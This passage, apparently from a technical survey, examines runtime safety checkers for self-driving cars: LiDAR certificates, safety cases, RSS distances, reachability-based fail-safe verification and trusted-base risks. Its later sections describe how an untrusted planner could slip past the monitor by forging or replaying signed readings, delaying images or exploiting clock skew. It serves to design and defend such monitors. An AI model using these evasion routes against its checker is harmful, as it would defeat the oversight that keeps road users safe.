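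The safety argument depends on how well the car brakes. An accepted certificate permits the car to drive on for one cycle. If the next certificate fails, the car has to stop within the space that the last accepted one showed to be clear. The length D of that space must therefore be at least vT + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, a the deceleration and T the time from the last accepted scan until the brakes take effect. At 20 m/s, with T = 0.3 seconds and a = 7.5 m/s², this is 32.7 metres. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 56 metres, but a certificate for 32.7 metres still passes. Worn tyres, a heavy load or a steep descent would have a similar effect.

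The scanner can give the checker wrong readings that are genuine and correctly signed. If a knock has turned the scanner's mounting by one degree, every point 30 metres away shifts sideways by half a metre, and the certificate describes a strip of road beside the car's actual path. The scanner can also miss a solid surface and report a point beyond it. Glass lets much of a laser pulse through, and a mirror-like surface can deflect the pulse to another object, whose echo then seems to come from behind the surface.

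The argument covers only obstacles of a chosen size or larger, so it doesn't rule out smaller objects, such as a tow rope between two vehicles. The certificate also provides no evidence that there is a road, because it only shows that certain objects are absent. Beams that cross the lane above the ground would also cross a trench or a missing section of bridge.

The last assumption is that the scene is static. A car approaching in the same lane from 35 metres away is beyond the 32.7 metres the certificate covers, so the certificate passes. But if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, they need more than 50 metres between them to stop. Certificates for traffic need further assumptions about what other road users may do.

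### Checking assumptions during operation

Rushby suggested that software could test some of these assumptions while a system runs. He was mainly interested in adaptive systems, such as flight controls that try to keep a damaged aircraft flying, because their designers cannot foresee every situation. His monitors would check properties taken from the system's assurance case, the general term for a safety case or a similar argument about some other property. If an assumption fails, the system might only record the failure, or it might start a recovery. In a car, such a monitor could compare the measured deceleration with the value of *a* used to calculate the stopping distance.

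A monitor cannot test every assumption directly. In August 2005, a unit that supplies motion data on a Boeing 777 restarted near Perth, Australia, with two faulty accelerometers. Its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random data. Rushby points out that a monitor could not have tested this assumption directly, because detecting a faulty component is not always feasible. The misaligned scanner poses the same problem if the car has nothing to compare it with.

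Rushby argues that monitors should also check properties of the whole system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The computer controlling the fuel pumps was calculating the right commands but could not send them, and the backup did not take over. The fault was in the requirements, so a monitor that checked the software against its detailed requirements would have found nothing wrong. He thinks a rule such as "the pumps must run at least once an hour" could have helped. The same reasoning applies to the height bound, because even a perfect implementation of the six checks leaves a gap of H + 2W.

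Schneider and Trapp developed a related idea, conditional safety certificates, for machines that connect to one another during operation. For example, a farmer might attach a baler from one manufacturer to a tractor from another and let the baler control the tractor's speed and steering. Engineers cannot examine every possible pair in advance, so each machine carries a list of the safety guarantees it can offer, each with a logical formula stating its conditions. When the machines connect, software evaluates the formulas and selects the strongest guarantee whose conditions are met. Full automation might require a guarantee that the tractor will not accelerate by itself from standstill, and a GPS position far from any houses. If these conditions fail, the baler might have to work without automatic steering.

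In both conditional certificates and certified control, experts do the reasoning at design time, leaving a small part to evaluate during operation. The baler relies on the tractor's guarantee because experts reviewed it earlier, whereas the LiDAR checker examines the readings directly and doesn't rely on the planner's claims. Conditional certificates can also grant several levels of operation, while the LiDAR checker only accepts or refuses.

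### The argument for a whole vehicle

A certificate justifies one manoeuvre for a fraction of a second. Companies that deploy self-driving vehicles have to justify much more, and usually do so with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. According to Rushby, the approach began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters.

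UL 4600 is a standard for judging the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) developed it with Philip Koopman of the engineering firm Edge Case Research and published the first edition. The standard requires a safety argument and lists topics the argument must address, but sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. Its scope statement, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

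The safety case of Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in the United States, had about 200 claims for driving on public roads with an operator behind the wheel and almost 500 for driving without one (Aurora, 2022). The claims cover the company's people, processes and culture as well as its vehicles. One is that Aurora measures safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. The evidence includes test results and process evidence, such as internal audit reports confirming that staff followed established procedures.

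If Aurora used certified control, the argument behind the checker would support only a few of these claims. The rest of the safety case would have to justify the assumptions the checker cannot test, for example by showing that mechanics inspect the brakes and realign the scanner if it gets knocked. Jackson and colleagues say the safety case must also justify the boundary of the trusted base, including the claim that no component outside it can interfere with the checker.

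The checker decides in milliseconds, but people need months to assess a safety case. In 2026, the firm Edge Case spent three months assessing Aurora's. It examined the structure of the entire case and a sample of the claims, using UL 4600 among other standards. It concluded that the case was well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. Aurora commissioned the review, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case discloses this and says he does not select projects or review or influence its reports. Both companies also have ties to UL 4600. Koopman, of Edge Case Research (Edge Case's former name), helped write the standard, and Aurora's chief safety officer, Nat Beuse, contributed to discussions of it when he worked for Uber.

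The review is weaker evidence than one by a firm with no ties to Aurora would be, though none of this shows that it was wrong. Edge Case chose which claims to examine, and its announcement does not give their number. If 10 out of 500 claims were unsound, an assessor who examined 50 at random would miss all 10 about a third of the time. An expert who knows where to look should do better. Waymo (2025) had earlier announced an audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which assessed Waymo's safety case programme against industry standards and best practices.

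### Who may change the argument

The argument is fixed in the sense that the planner cannot alter it while the car drives. Engineers can still alter it whenever they update the checker, and they need new proofs only if they change the checks themselves. The lemma and the code proof hold for any value of G, so both remain valid if an update raises G from 0.9 to 1.2 metres, but the checker will then miss some obstacles that it used to catch. Moving the system to a heavier vehicle or an icier region also requires no change to the code or the proofs, but it can make the braking assumption false.

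Jackson and colleagues leave the thresholds to the designer. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so it does not say how large an undetected obstacle may be. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that an independent assessor must examine the safety case but may work for the developer, and that the developer need not publish the case. At Aurora, a board of senior leaders and executives reviews each safety case and can approve it, attach restrictions or postpone the operation. The company prepares a new case when it adopts a new vehicle platform or removes the human operator. Under arrangements like these, a company could loosen its own checker without outside consent, unless a regulator or a contract required it.

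The evidence for a change often comes from operation. Jaradat and Punnekkat note in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* that developers sometimes cannot wait for good operational evidence and have to build a safety case on the evidence they have. Rushby's monitors could help supply the missing evidence, because their logs would show which assumptions fail in practice and which situations the tests missed.

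But operational data would tend to favour loosening the checks. Each false refusal stops a vehicle and annoys its passengers, so a fleet would soon collect many examples. Collisions with obstacles that the checks missed should be rare, and a fleet could drive for years without one. A drop in refusals after G rises from 0.9 to 1.2 metres is therefore poor evidence that the change was safe. The engineers would need to know how often obstacles between those two widths appear within the stopping distance, and how often the planner would miss them.

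## Certifying actions among moving road users

The LiDAR certificate assumes a static scene, but a cyclist waiting at the kerb or a car in the next lane can move into the clear stretch a second after the scan. Guajardo and colleagues' certificate helps by giving every object a velocity, but a velocity describes only the object's current motion.

No certificate can rule out every collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway with vehicles on all sides. Any of those vehicles could hit the car whatever it does, and the car could avoid such situations only by staying parked. A certificate for moving traffic must therefore assume a stated limit on how other road users may move, and include a manoeuvre that keeps the car clear of them as long as they stay within that limit.

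### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car that follows the rules may still be hit, but it should not cause a collision. The simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. The rear car must be able to stop without a collision even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The required distance depends on six quantities:

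- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the response time before the rear car starts to brake
- α, the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
- b, the lowest deceleration with which the rear car then brakes
- B, the highest deceleration of the front car

In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for the whole response time. It covers v_r·ρ + ½αρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + αρ. It then needs a further (v_r + αρ)²/(2b) to stop, while the front car stops within v_f²/(2B). The initial gap must exceed the difference:

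d = v_r·ρ + ½αρ² + (v_r + αρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

The formula compares only where the cars stop, so the proof also has to rule out a collision before they stop. The proof assumes that b is smaller than B. If the rear car is faster at the start, the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. If the front car is faster, the gap grows until the speeds are equal and then shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers the gap at the end.

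For two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, α = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/10 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres

This is about 1.5 seconds of travel, less than the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach. If the rear car does not accelerate during the response time, the distance falls to 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 metres. Almost all of the difference comes from the 1 m/s gained by accelerating, which lengthens the braking distance by 4.1 metres. A checker that receives the proposed action could use the shorter distance whenever the action does not accelerate the car.

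The other parameters matter more:

| Change to the example | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.35 |
| No acceleration during the response time | 25.00 |
| Response time of 1 s | 44.40 |
| Own braking of 4 m/s² | 40.38 |
| Own braking of 7 m/s² | 16.75 |
| Lead braking of 10 m/s² | 34.35 |
| Lead car stops instantly | 54.35 |

The rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake, so the designer has to assume a maximum, B. If B is too low, the front car may brake harder than the proof assumes, and the cars may collide. If B is very high, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set values such as B.

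When the gap falls below d, the rear car may use up its response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is stationary, it must not start. A car that begins at rest and always follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each one and obeys the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

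### Collisions before the cars stop

The assumption that b is smaller than B may not hold when a car follows a heavy lorry, because the car may well be able to brake harder. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff also cover this case in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*. They start from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a driver to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but does not specify the distance. They derive it in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In their model, both vehicles start braking fully at the same instant, so the reaction time is zero.

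The collision check has three cases, depending on where the rear car would stop. If it would stop short of the front vehicle's initial position, there is no collision. If it would stop level with or beyond the front vehicle's final position, there is a collision. If it would stop between those positions, the vehicles may still collide while both are moving.

Take a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s², 8 metres behind a lorry at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the lorry needs 50, so the car would come to rest 1.75 metres behind the lorry. But after one second the car has covered 26 metres and the lorry 18, and the gap is gone. (The numbers are invented.) In this situation the required distance is:

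(v_r − v_f)²/(2(b − B)) = 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres

With the same values and no response time, the RSS formula gives a gap of 6.25 metres. The RSS proof doesn't cover these values, but this isn't apparent from the formula itself. Assuming that the lorry could also brake at 8 m/s² would make the formula valid again, but would increase the gap to 31.25 metres.

Rizaldi and colleagues proved that their checker accepts a distance exactly when the model contains no collision. They used Isabelle to generate an executable program from the verified definition and ran it on recorded traffic from US Highway 101. The program's results depend on the specification of the safe distance, Isabelle's code generator, the compiler, and the measured speeds, gap and braking limits, although they write that one only has to trust the specification. They also consider a version that takes a range for each measurement,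 which can allow for sensor error but may reject some safe distances. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the full proof and suggest using the checker to check path planners while a vehicle drives.

### Where others could be

A rule for a single lane does not cover an intersection. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, cite a report that the CARLA simulator's autopilot behaved dangerously at an intersection even with an RSS library as a safeguard. The library was applying essentially the single-lane rule. Haydon and colleagues developed software that automatically derives the safety condition for an intersection, but RSS still needs a rule and a proof for each type of scene.

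For every moment in the next few seconds, set-based verification computes each road user's reachable set, which contains every position the road user could occupy under stated limits on its motion. An action is safe under those limits if, at each moment, the car doesn't overlap any of the sets for that moment. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested this method in drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

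The simplest limit is a maximum acceleration a in any direction. After t seconds, the centre of the road user lies within ½at² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. For a car with a limit of 8 m/s², that radius is 1 metre after half a second, 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three. The set must also include the road user's length and width and allow for errors in the measured position and speed.

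In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff shrink these sets by also assuming that vehicles do not reverse in their lane, that they stop accelerating at a chosen maximum speed, and that they change lanes only if the new lane runs in the same direction.

The comparison must also cover the time between calculation steps. At 20 m/s, a car moves 10 metres in half a second, so a check at half-second intervals could miss a collision. Pek and colleagues therefore compute one set that covers everything that could happen during each short interval. They do the same for the car itself, because wind, sensor noise and imperfect steering keep it from following its trajectory exactly.

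### A way out in every cycle

Reachable sets grow so fast that a ten-second plan would almost never pass verification. Pek and colleagues let the planner base its intended trajectory on what other drivers will probably do. A safety layer between the planner and the vehicle's controls verifies only the first part of that trajectory, followed by a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from it and brings the car to a safe state. The car may follow the intended trajectory up to the branching point, but continues past it only if the safety layer has found a new fail-safe trajectory by then.

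Suppose the car has permission to drive on for half a second and then brake to a stop. During that half second, a van in the next lane starts to move across, and the safety layer can't find a new combination that avoids all the reachable sets. The car therefore begins to brake at the branching point. Braking is still safe because the reachable set computed at the start already included this possibility. If the van returns to its lane while the car is braking, the safety layer may find a new trajectory that lets the car drive on.

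The argument that the car is always safe is an induction, and Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, state its core. If the car has a verified fail-safe trajectory in one cycle, it either finds another for the next cycle or carries out the one it has. Either way it is always following a trajectory that has passed the check. The induction needs these premises:

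- The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory. A parked car that simply stays where it is can satisfy this.
- The monitor knows about every relevant road user, and the true position and speed of each lie within the assumed measurement error. Where the sensors cannot see, the monitor allows for road users that might be there.
- Every road user stays within the assumed limits until the fail-safe trajectory ends.
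- The car follows its trajectory to within the deviation for which the check allowed.
- The result for the next trajectory arrives before the car reaches the branching point. If it does not, the car can still execute the old fail-safe trajectory.
- The fail-safe trajectory ends in a state that remains safe indefinitely.

Because the induction assumes a safe start, the system cannot be switched on in the middle of an emergency. If a human driver hands over control at 20 m/s with a 5-metre gap to the car in front, there may be no trajectory that passes the check, and then the induction cannot start. Pek and colleagues handle missing results by keeping the last fail-safe trajectory in redundant memory, so the car can still execute it if the computer running the safety layer fails. They argue that the safety layer then needs no second computer.

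The premise about the end state is the hardest to satisfy on a real road. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachability checks to driving decisions proposed by a language model and requires its fail-safe solutions to end in an "invariably safe state". A car stopped in a motorway lane is in such a state only if the drivers behind it can stop or go around, and stopping there has other drawbacks.

### Road users that the sensors cannot see

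A hidden road user would violate the assumption of complete knowledge, so Orzechowski and colleagues place an imaginary one at each relevant edge of the sensors' field of view. It can be anywhere along that edge, with any speed and heading within set ranges. They then compute a single reachable set that covers all these possibilities. This takes far less computation than simulating thousands of randomly chosen hidden vehicles, which would still prove nothing about the vehicles that weren't simulated.

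When a parked container hides a side road that has right of way, a self-driving car must allow for a hidden car approaching the crossing. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest allowing for moderate speeding, for example 110% of the limit. If the limit is 50 km/h, that is 15.3 m/s, and a car hidden 20 metres from the crossing point could reach it in 1.3 seconds. The self-driving car must therefore be able either to clear the crossing within that time or to stop before it. As it creeps forward and sees further down the side road, the nearest possible hidden car is farther away, and at some point a trajectory across the junction passes the check.

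Orzechowski and colleagues ignore the edges of the visible area on lanes that never meet the car's route, lanes on which traffic is driving out of view, the car's own lane behind it, and lanes without right of way. The last exclusion assumes that hidden drivers give way, so the prediction leaves out one who runs a stop sign. The fail-safe trajectory also has to end within the visible area, because a stationary vehicle could be just beyond it.

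Orzechowski and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenarios, using an idealised sensor with a 50-metre range in every direction. The method depends on the map, on locating the car on it, and on detecting visible obstacles and hidden areas.

### What the tests measured

Pek and colleagues demonstrated their safety layer on a highway scenario from CommonRoad, a public collection of test scenes for motion planners, and on an urban scenario recorded by BMW. The software, written in C++ and Python, ran on a 1.4 GHz processor. In the highway scenario, the planner assumed that all other vehicles would hold their speed, and the fail-safe trajectory swerved onto the hard shoulder. The two scenarios illustrate how the method works but are too few to establish how often the safety layer would intervene in ordinary traffic.

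For both scenarios, they limited acceleration to 8 m/s² for vehicles and 0.6 m/s² for pedestrians. The pedestrian limit looks too low. It allows a person standing at the kerb to move only 30 centimetres in the first second, but someone who steps off briskly and reaches a walking speed of 1.4 m/s in that second covers about 70 centimetres. That person could be outside the predicted set even if the software's result was correct for the limits it received.

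*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) followed with a larger evaluation, using critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users. This is a demanding test of the safety layer because such a planner constantly proposes dangerous actions. But road users in a recording cannot react to the simulated car, so the test provides little evidence about how other drivers would respond to its braking. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an announcement by the Technical University of Munich, Althoff says that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in the simulations. Althoff helped design the method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

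*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested a monitor of this kind on a one-tenth-scale racing car with several controllers, some of them learned, and varied the speed, the number of opponents and the amount of uncertainty. The monitor computes every position its own car could reach after the proposed command and switches to a safety controller if any overlaps an obstacle. It assumes that opposing cars keep their speed and direction for a short time. On a full-size road, a car that braked at 8 m/s² would be 4 metres behind its predicted position after one second. The guarantee therefore covers uncertainty about the monitored car's own motion much better than unexpected moves by other drivers.

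### What the planner can supply

In Pek and colleagues' design, the planner sends only its intended trajectory. The safety layer predicts the other road users' movements, searches for a fail-safe trajectory and verifies the result. Their prototype modules have "only a few thousand lines of code", which they consider small enough for automated proof tools. The modules are still about a hundred times as long as the 32-line LiDAR checker.

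The search for a fail-safe trajectory, which uses numerical optimisation, can stay outside the trusted base because the verification step checks whatever the search returns. The planner could do this search instead, as *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes. In that system, separate software components propose behaviours such as staying in lane, changing lanes or parking, and each submits an intended trajectory and a fail-safe one. A verifier tests the fail-safe trajectory against the worst-case positions of other road users. If it rejects a lane change, the system tries the next-best behaviour.

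In their general scheme, the last resort, such as an emergency stop, does not have to pass verification. This is simple and ensures that the car always has an action available, but the induction requires a verified fallback. The fallback should be the trajectory that passed verification in the previous cycle, since an unchecked emergency stop could leave the car on a level crossing.

The planner could also supply evidence that its trajectory avoids a particular reachable set. Suppose that one second from now a cyclist's reachable set, including the bicycle, fits within a circle with a radius of 2.5 metres, centred 12 metres ahead of the car's present position and 4 metres to the right. By then, the car will occupy a rectangle from 6 to 11 metres ahead, extending 1 metre to either side. The planner only needs to supply a direction, in this case "right". The circle's centre is 3 metres to the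 right of the car's edge, so subtracting the radius leaves a gap of half a metre. If the planner had supplied "ahead", the test would have failed, because the centre is only 1 metre beyond the front of the car. A poorly chosen direction can therefore make the test reject a trajectory that avoids the reachable set, but it cannot make the test accept one that overlaps it.

With 10 road users and 30 time intervals, the checker runs 300 short tests per cycle. It must compute the circles itself or confirm that the planner's circles are large enough, since otherwise the planner could pass the tests by making them tiny. Finding the direction also takes little computation for shapes this simple, so most of the reduction in computation comes from moving the search for the fail-safe trajectory out of the checker.

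| Design | What the planner sends | What the monitor does | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | Nothing beyond the current state | Compares the gap with a proven formula | Speeds, gap, braking limits |
| Pek and colleagues | Intended trajectory | Computes reachable sets, finds a fail-safe trajectory, tests for overlap | List of road users, map, motion limits, set computation, overlap test |
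| Spieker and colleagues | Intended and fail-safe trajectories | Tests the fail-safe trajectory against worst-case positions | The same, with no search in the monitor |
| Fully supplied evidence | Both trajectories, reachable sets and directions | Confirms that the sets are large enough and tests each direction | List of road users, map, motion limits, two short tests |

Every design that uses reachable sets depends on the list of road users. The LiDAR certificate avoids this dependence by using only distant points. A cyclist missing from the list has no reachable set, so the trajectory passes the check more easily. The evidence must therefore also show that the list is complete, for example by accounting for every LiDAR point, as Guajardo and colleagues tried to do.

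### Certified stopping

The closest published design to a full certificate of this kind is for ground robots in static surroundings. In *Planning to Stop*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) built GeoDiff, a planner that attaches to each motion a certificate that the robot will hit nothing and will stop inside its goal. They credit the general idea to proof-carrying code and certified control.

GeoDiff divides the motion into short pieces. For each piece, the certificate must establish a direction in which every part of the robot is clear of each obstacle, allowing for uncertainty in position and heading. It must cover both normal driving and braking from any moment when the robot might have to abort. Every position where the robot could come to rest must also lie inside the goal. The verifier rechecks all of this against the original task. If only the stopping condition fails, the planner can use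 the details of the failure to shift the last part of the motion and resubmit it.

Zheng and colleagues state six assumptions for their theorem. The most important for a car are that the map includes everything that could occupy space while the certificate is valid, that tracking and braking stay within their stated bounds, and that the robot finishes and stops before the certificate expires. They have no machine-checked proof of the verifier.

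In the main test, a robot measuring 0.90 by 0.62 metres had to go through a doorway, turn and stop. The maps came from real floor plans, scaled so that the median door was 0.9 metres wide. With 15 seconds of computing time and a tolerance of 5 centimetres at the goal, GeoDiff certified 61 of 139 tasks. A version that checked the same stopping condition, but did not repair failed candidates or reuse earlier calculations, certified 44. With 5 seconds, GeoDiff certified 20.

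Other planners found routes far more often than the verifier could certify them. The best of these produced a route for 119 of the 139 tasks, but only 13 led to a certificate in time. The other 106 routes may still have been safe. Software first had to convert each route into the limited set of motions that the verifier supports, and many candidates failed after this conversion. Some of the 139 tasks may also have no certifiable solution. The result suggests that adding certificates to an existing planner would cause many refusals unless engineers also redesign the planner to produce motions that are easy to certify.

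Refusals depend on the planner's search. On a second set of maps, GeoDiff certified 109 of 270 tasks for a wheelchair-shaped robot with a tolerance of 5 centimetres, but only 97 with a tolerance of 15. Any motion within the 5-centimetre tolerance is also within the 15-centimetre one, so the drop must come from how the planner spent its limited time.

A car could not wait 15 seconds for a certificate while its surroundings change. Its task is usually easier than stopping within 5 centimetres of a mark, since most fail-safe trajectories only need to end somewhere safe. But moving obstacles would require a reachable set for every time interval, and GeoDiff's published tests do not measure how many actions would be certified in that case.

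### Lawful and unlawful behaviour

A common objection is that worst-case prediction would stop traffic. If every car can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction, an oncoming car could be anywhere within 36 metres of its expected position after three seconds. That area covers every lane of an ordinary road, so two cars could never pass each other. Pek and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe regions may grow until they block the whole drivable area.

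Predictions of other road users can be limited to lawful behaviour. An oncoming driver who obeys the rules stays on the correct side of the road, so the predicted reachable set leaves the self-driving car's lane free. Short fail-safe trajectories also help, because they require only a few seconds of prediction. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call the resulting property legal safety, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The limits in RSS serve a similar purpose by defining what a careful driver can reasonably assume about others.

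Predicting only lawful movements makes the method usable, but it enlarges the trusted base. To compute where an oncoming car may lawfully go, the monitor needs information about lane positions, directions of travel and right of way. A prediction based only on maximum acceleration does not require this information. If the map shows a two-way street as one-way, the monitor may leave out legal oncoming traffic.

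Drivers also often break the rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German traffic rules into logical formulas and tests them on recordings of motorway merges in Germany and China. Drivers followed the vehicle ahead at less than the safe distance about 8% of the time in the German recording and about 4% in the Chinese one. In both, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind.

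These figures depend on the parameters. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than Rizaldi and colleagues, which they attribute to allowing for a reaction time of one second where Rizaldi and colleagues allowed for none. Their dataset also concentrates on dense traffic, so the rates on an open road are probably lower. Most violations do no harm, because the car in front rarely brakes as hard as the rule assumes. But they show that the premise about other road users routinely fails, and the proof gives no protection against a driver who is breaking the rule.

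When a road user violates an assumption, Pek and colleagues drop that assumption for that road user alone. If a car crosses into the wrong lane, for example, its reachable set expands to include that lane. But the set expands only after the violation, and the fail-safe trajectory in force at that moment relied on the old assumption.

Suppose an oncoming car swerves into the self-driving car's lane from 60 metres away, with both travelling at 20 m/s. If neither brakes, they collide after 1.5 seconds. If the self-driving car immediately brakes at 7.5 m/s² and the other car keeps coming, they still collide after 1.8 seconds, at a combined speed of about 26 m/s instead of 40. Braking makes the crash less severe, but a check could have prevented it only by forbidding the car to use a two-way road at that speed.

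Designers can account for the most common violations without allowing for every possible behavior. Orzechowski and colleagues, for example, allow for drivers at 110% of the speed limit. Each such allowance delays the self-driving car. At the crossing with the parked container, allowing for drivers at 150% of the limit would reduce the time before a hidden car could arrive from 1.3 seconds to just under 1 second. The self-driving car would have to creep further forward before any trajectory across passed the check, and at some junctions it might not be able to cross at all. Local measurements like those of Esterle and colleagues could help designers decide which violations are common enough to justify that delay.

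## What the checker has to trust

A correct checker does not make a car safe if the scanner is misaligned or the brakes have faded. Jackson and colleagues therefore count the sensors, the low-level control software and the actuators as part of the trusted base, along with the checker. The design also depends on keys, clocks, a compiler and a processor. Any item in this table could let an unsafe action through while everything else works. (The failures are illustrations, not reported incidents.)

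| Trusted item | A failure that lets an unsafe action pass |
|---|---|
| Sensors | An attacker's laser creates false distant echoes, and the scanner signs them. |
| Calibration | After a repair, the stored mounting angle is wrong, so the readings describe a strip of road beside the car's path. |
| Speed measurement | The car travels at 20 m/s but measures 15. The checker asks for 15 metres of braking distance when the car needs 26.7. |
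| Signing keys | The planner obtains the scanner's key and signs invented points. |
| Clocks | The checker's clock runs behind, so old readings look recent. |
| Checker code | A programmer omits the test for the bottom row, so beams that pass over a low obstacle are enough. |
| Compiler | An optimisation replaces "f ≥ D" with "not f < D". If f is the special value "not a number", the first test fails and the second passes. |
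| Processor | A hardware fault flips the bit that stores the checker's verdict. |
| Channel to the actuators | The planner sends steering commands directly over a shared network, bypassing the checker. |
| Low-level control | The car drifts half a metre off the approved path and hits something outside the checked strip. |
| Brakes | The brakes overheat, so the car needs more than the calculated distance to stop. |

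### Signing the readings

The evidence reaches the checker through the planner, so the checker must be able to tell real readings from invented ones. The sensor can use a secret key to compute a short code from each reading, and the code will no longer match if the reading is changed. In a shared-secret scheme, the sensor and the checker hold the same key. In a public-key scheme, such as RSA or Ed25519, the sensor signs with a private key and the checker verifies with a public key, which cannot create signatures.

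Jackson and colleagues left signing out of their LiDAR prototype but timed four signature schemes on 100 points. The last column shows the signing times scaled up to a full scan of 25,000 points.

| Scheme | Sign 100 points (ms) | Sign and verify 100 points (ms) | Sign 25,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing with a shared secret | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.15 s |
| Ed25519 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 1.4 s |
| RSA | 501.8 | 506.1 | 125 s |
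| DSS | 296.9 | 805.5 | 74 s |

They rule out RSA and DSS and think the shared secret is probably best, although the scanner and the checker would first need a safe way to exchange it. They do not mention that a planner able to read the checker's memory could use the secret to forge readings, which it could not do with a public key.

One hundred points is about the right number for the checker, since a typical certificate contains about 70. But the scanner has to sign its readings before the planner selects any, so it must sign all 25,000. Even with the shared secret, this would take 150 milliseconds at the measured speed, but the next scan arrives after 50. Dedicated hardware should be faster. The scanner could also sign points in blocks of ten, which would take roughly 15 milliseconds if signing a block took as long as signing a point. The planner would then have to send whole blocks and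 mark the points it uses.

The signature must also cover the time of the reading. In the published LiDAR certificate, a point consists only of three coordinates. If a person steps in front of the car and blocks a beam that used to reach a wall 40 metres away, the planner could fill the gap with the wall point from a second earlier, because a signature on the coordinates alone would still be valid.

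Correctly signed readings can still be wrong, and such errors are more harmful here than in a conventional monitor because the planner can choose which readings to use. In the earlier worked example, with a person standing 5 metres ahead, a scanner of this density would send about 25 beams per row at the person. If any of the middle 19 wrongly returned a distant reading, that one point would close the gap in its row. With an error rate of 1% (an invented figure) and independent errors, this would happen in a given row in about 17% of scans, and in all three rows at once in about one scan in 190.

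This can happen without a malicious planner, because the planner routinely deletes near points and keeps the rest. A monitor that received every reading would have about two dozen near echoes next to the false one. A checker could reduce the risk by requiring several points in each stretch of the lane, or agreement between successive scans, but either requirement would cause more false refusals.

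### Freshness and clocks

The group did implement signing in a separate camera prototype, whose certificates show where the lane is. At startup, the simulated camera generates a key pair and sends the public key to the monitor over a one-time connection. It then picks dashcam images at random, and timestamps and signs each one. The monitor accepts an image only if the signature is valid, the image is newer than any it has already received, and the camera produced it within the last 0.8 seconds.

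Jackson and colleagues wrote four faulty controllers to attack this system. One proposed wrong lane lines, one altered the image or its timestamp, one sent old images and one sent nothing. The monitor detected all four. These were simple attacks that its designers had anticipated, so the tests show that each check works but provide little evidence of how the monitor would handle an attack that nobody foresaw.

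A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 24 metres in 0.8 seconds. The planner could delay every image by just under 0.8 seconds and still pass, because each image would be newer than the last. The monitor's two time limits can also add up. If it accepts an image that is almost 0.8 seconds old and then receives nothing, it waits another 0.8 seconds before ordering a stop. By then the car is 48 metres past where the camera took the image, and it needs another 60 metres to stop at 7.5 m/s². A certificate that the road is clear would have to cover all 108 metres if it used the same limits.

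In the prototype, the camera and the monitor share the host computer's clock. In a car they would probably have separate clocks. If the checker's clock were half a second behind the camera's, the checker would accept images up to 1.3 seconds old, and the car travels 39 metres in that time. The checker can't safely set its clock by a signal from the planner, because the planner could hold that signal back. Network security systems commonly solve this problem with a fresh random number, which the checker would send to the sensor and the sensor would include in its next signed reading. A reading that contains the number must be more recent than the request, so the checker only has to measure the time since it sent the request.

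### Values that the planner supplies

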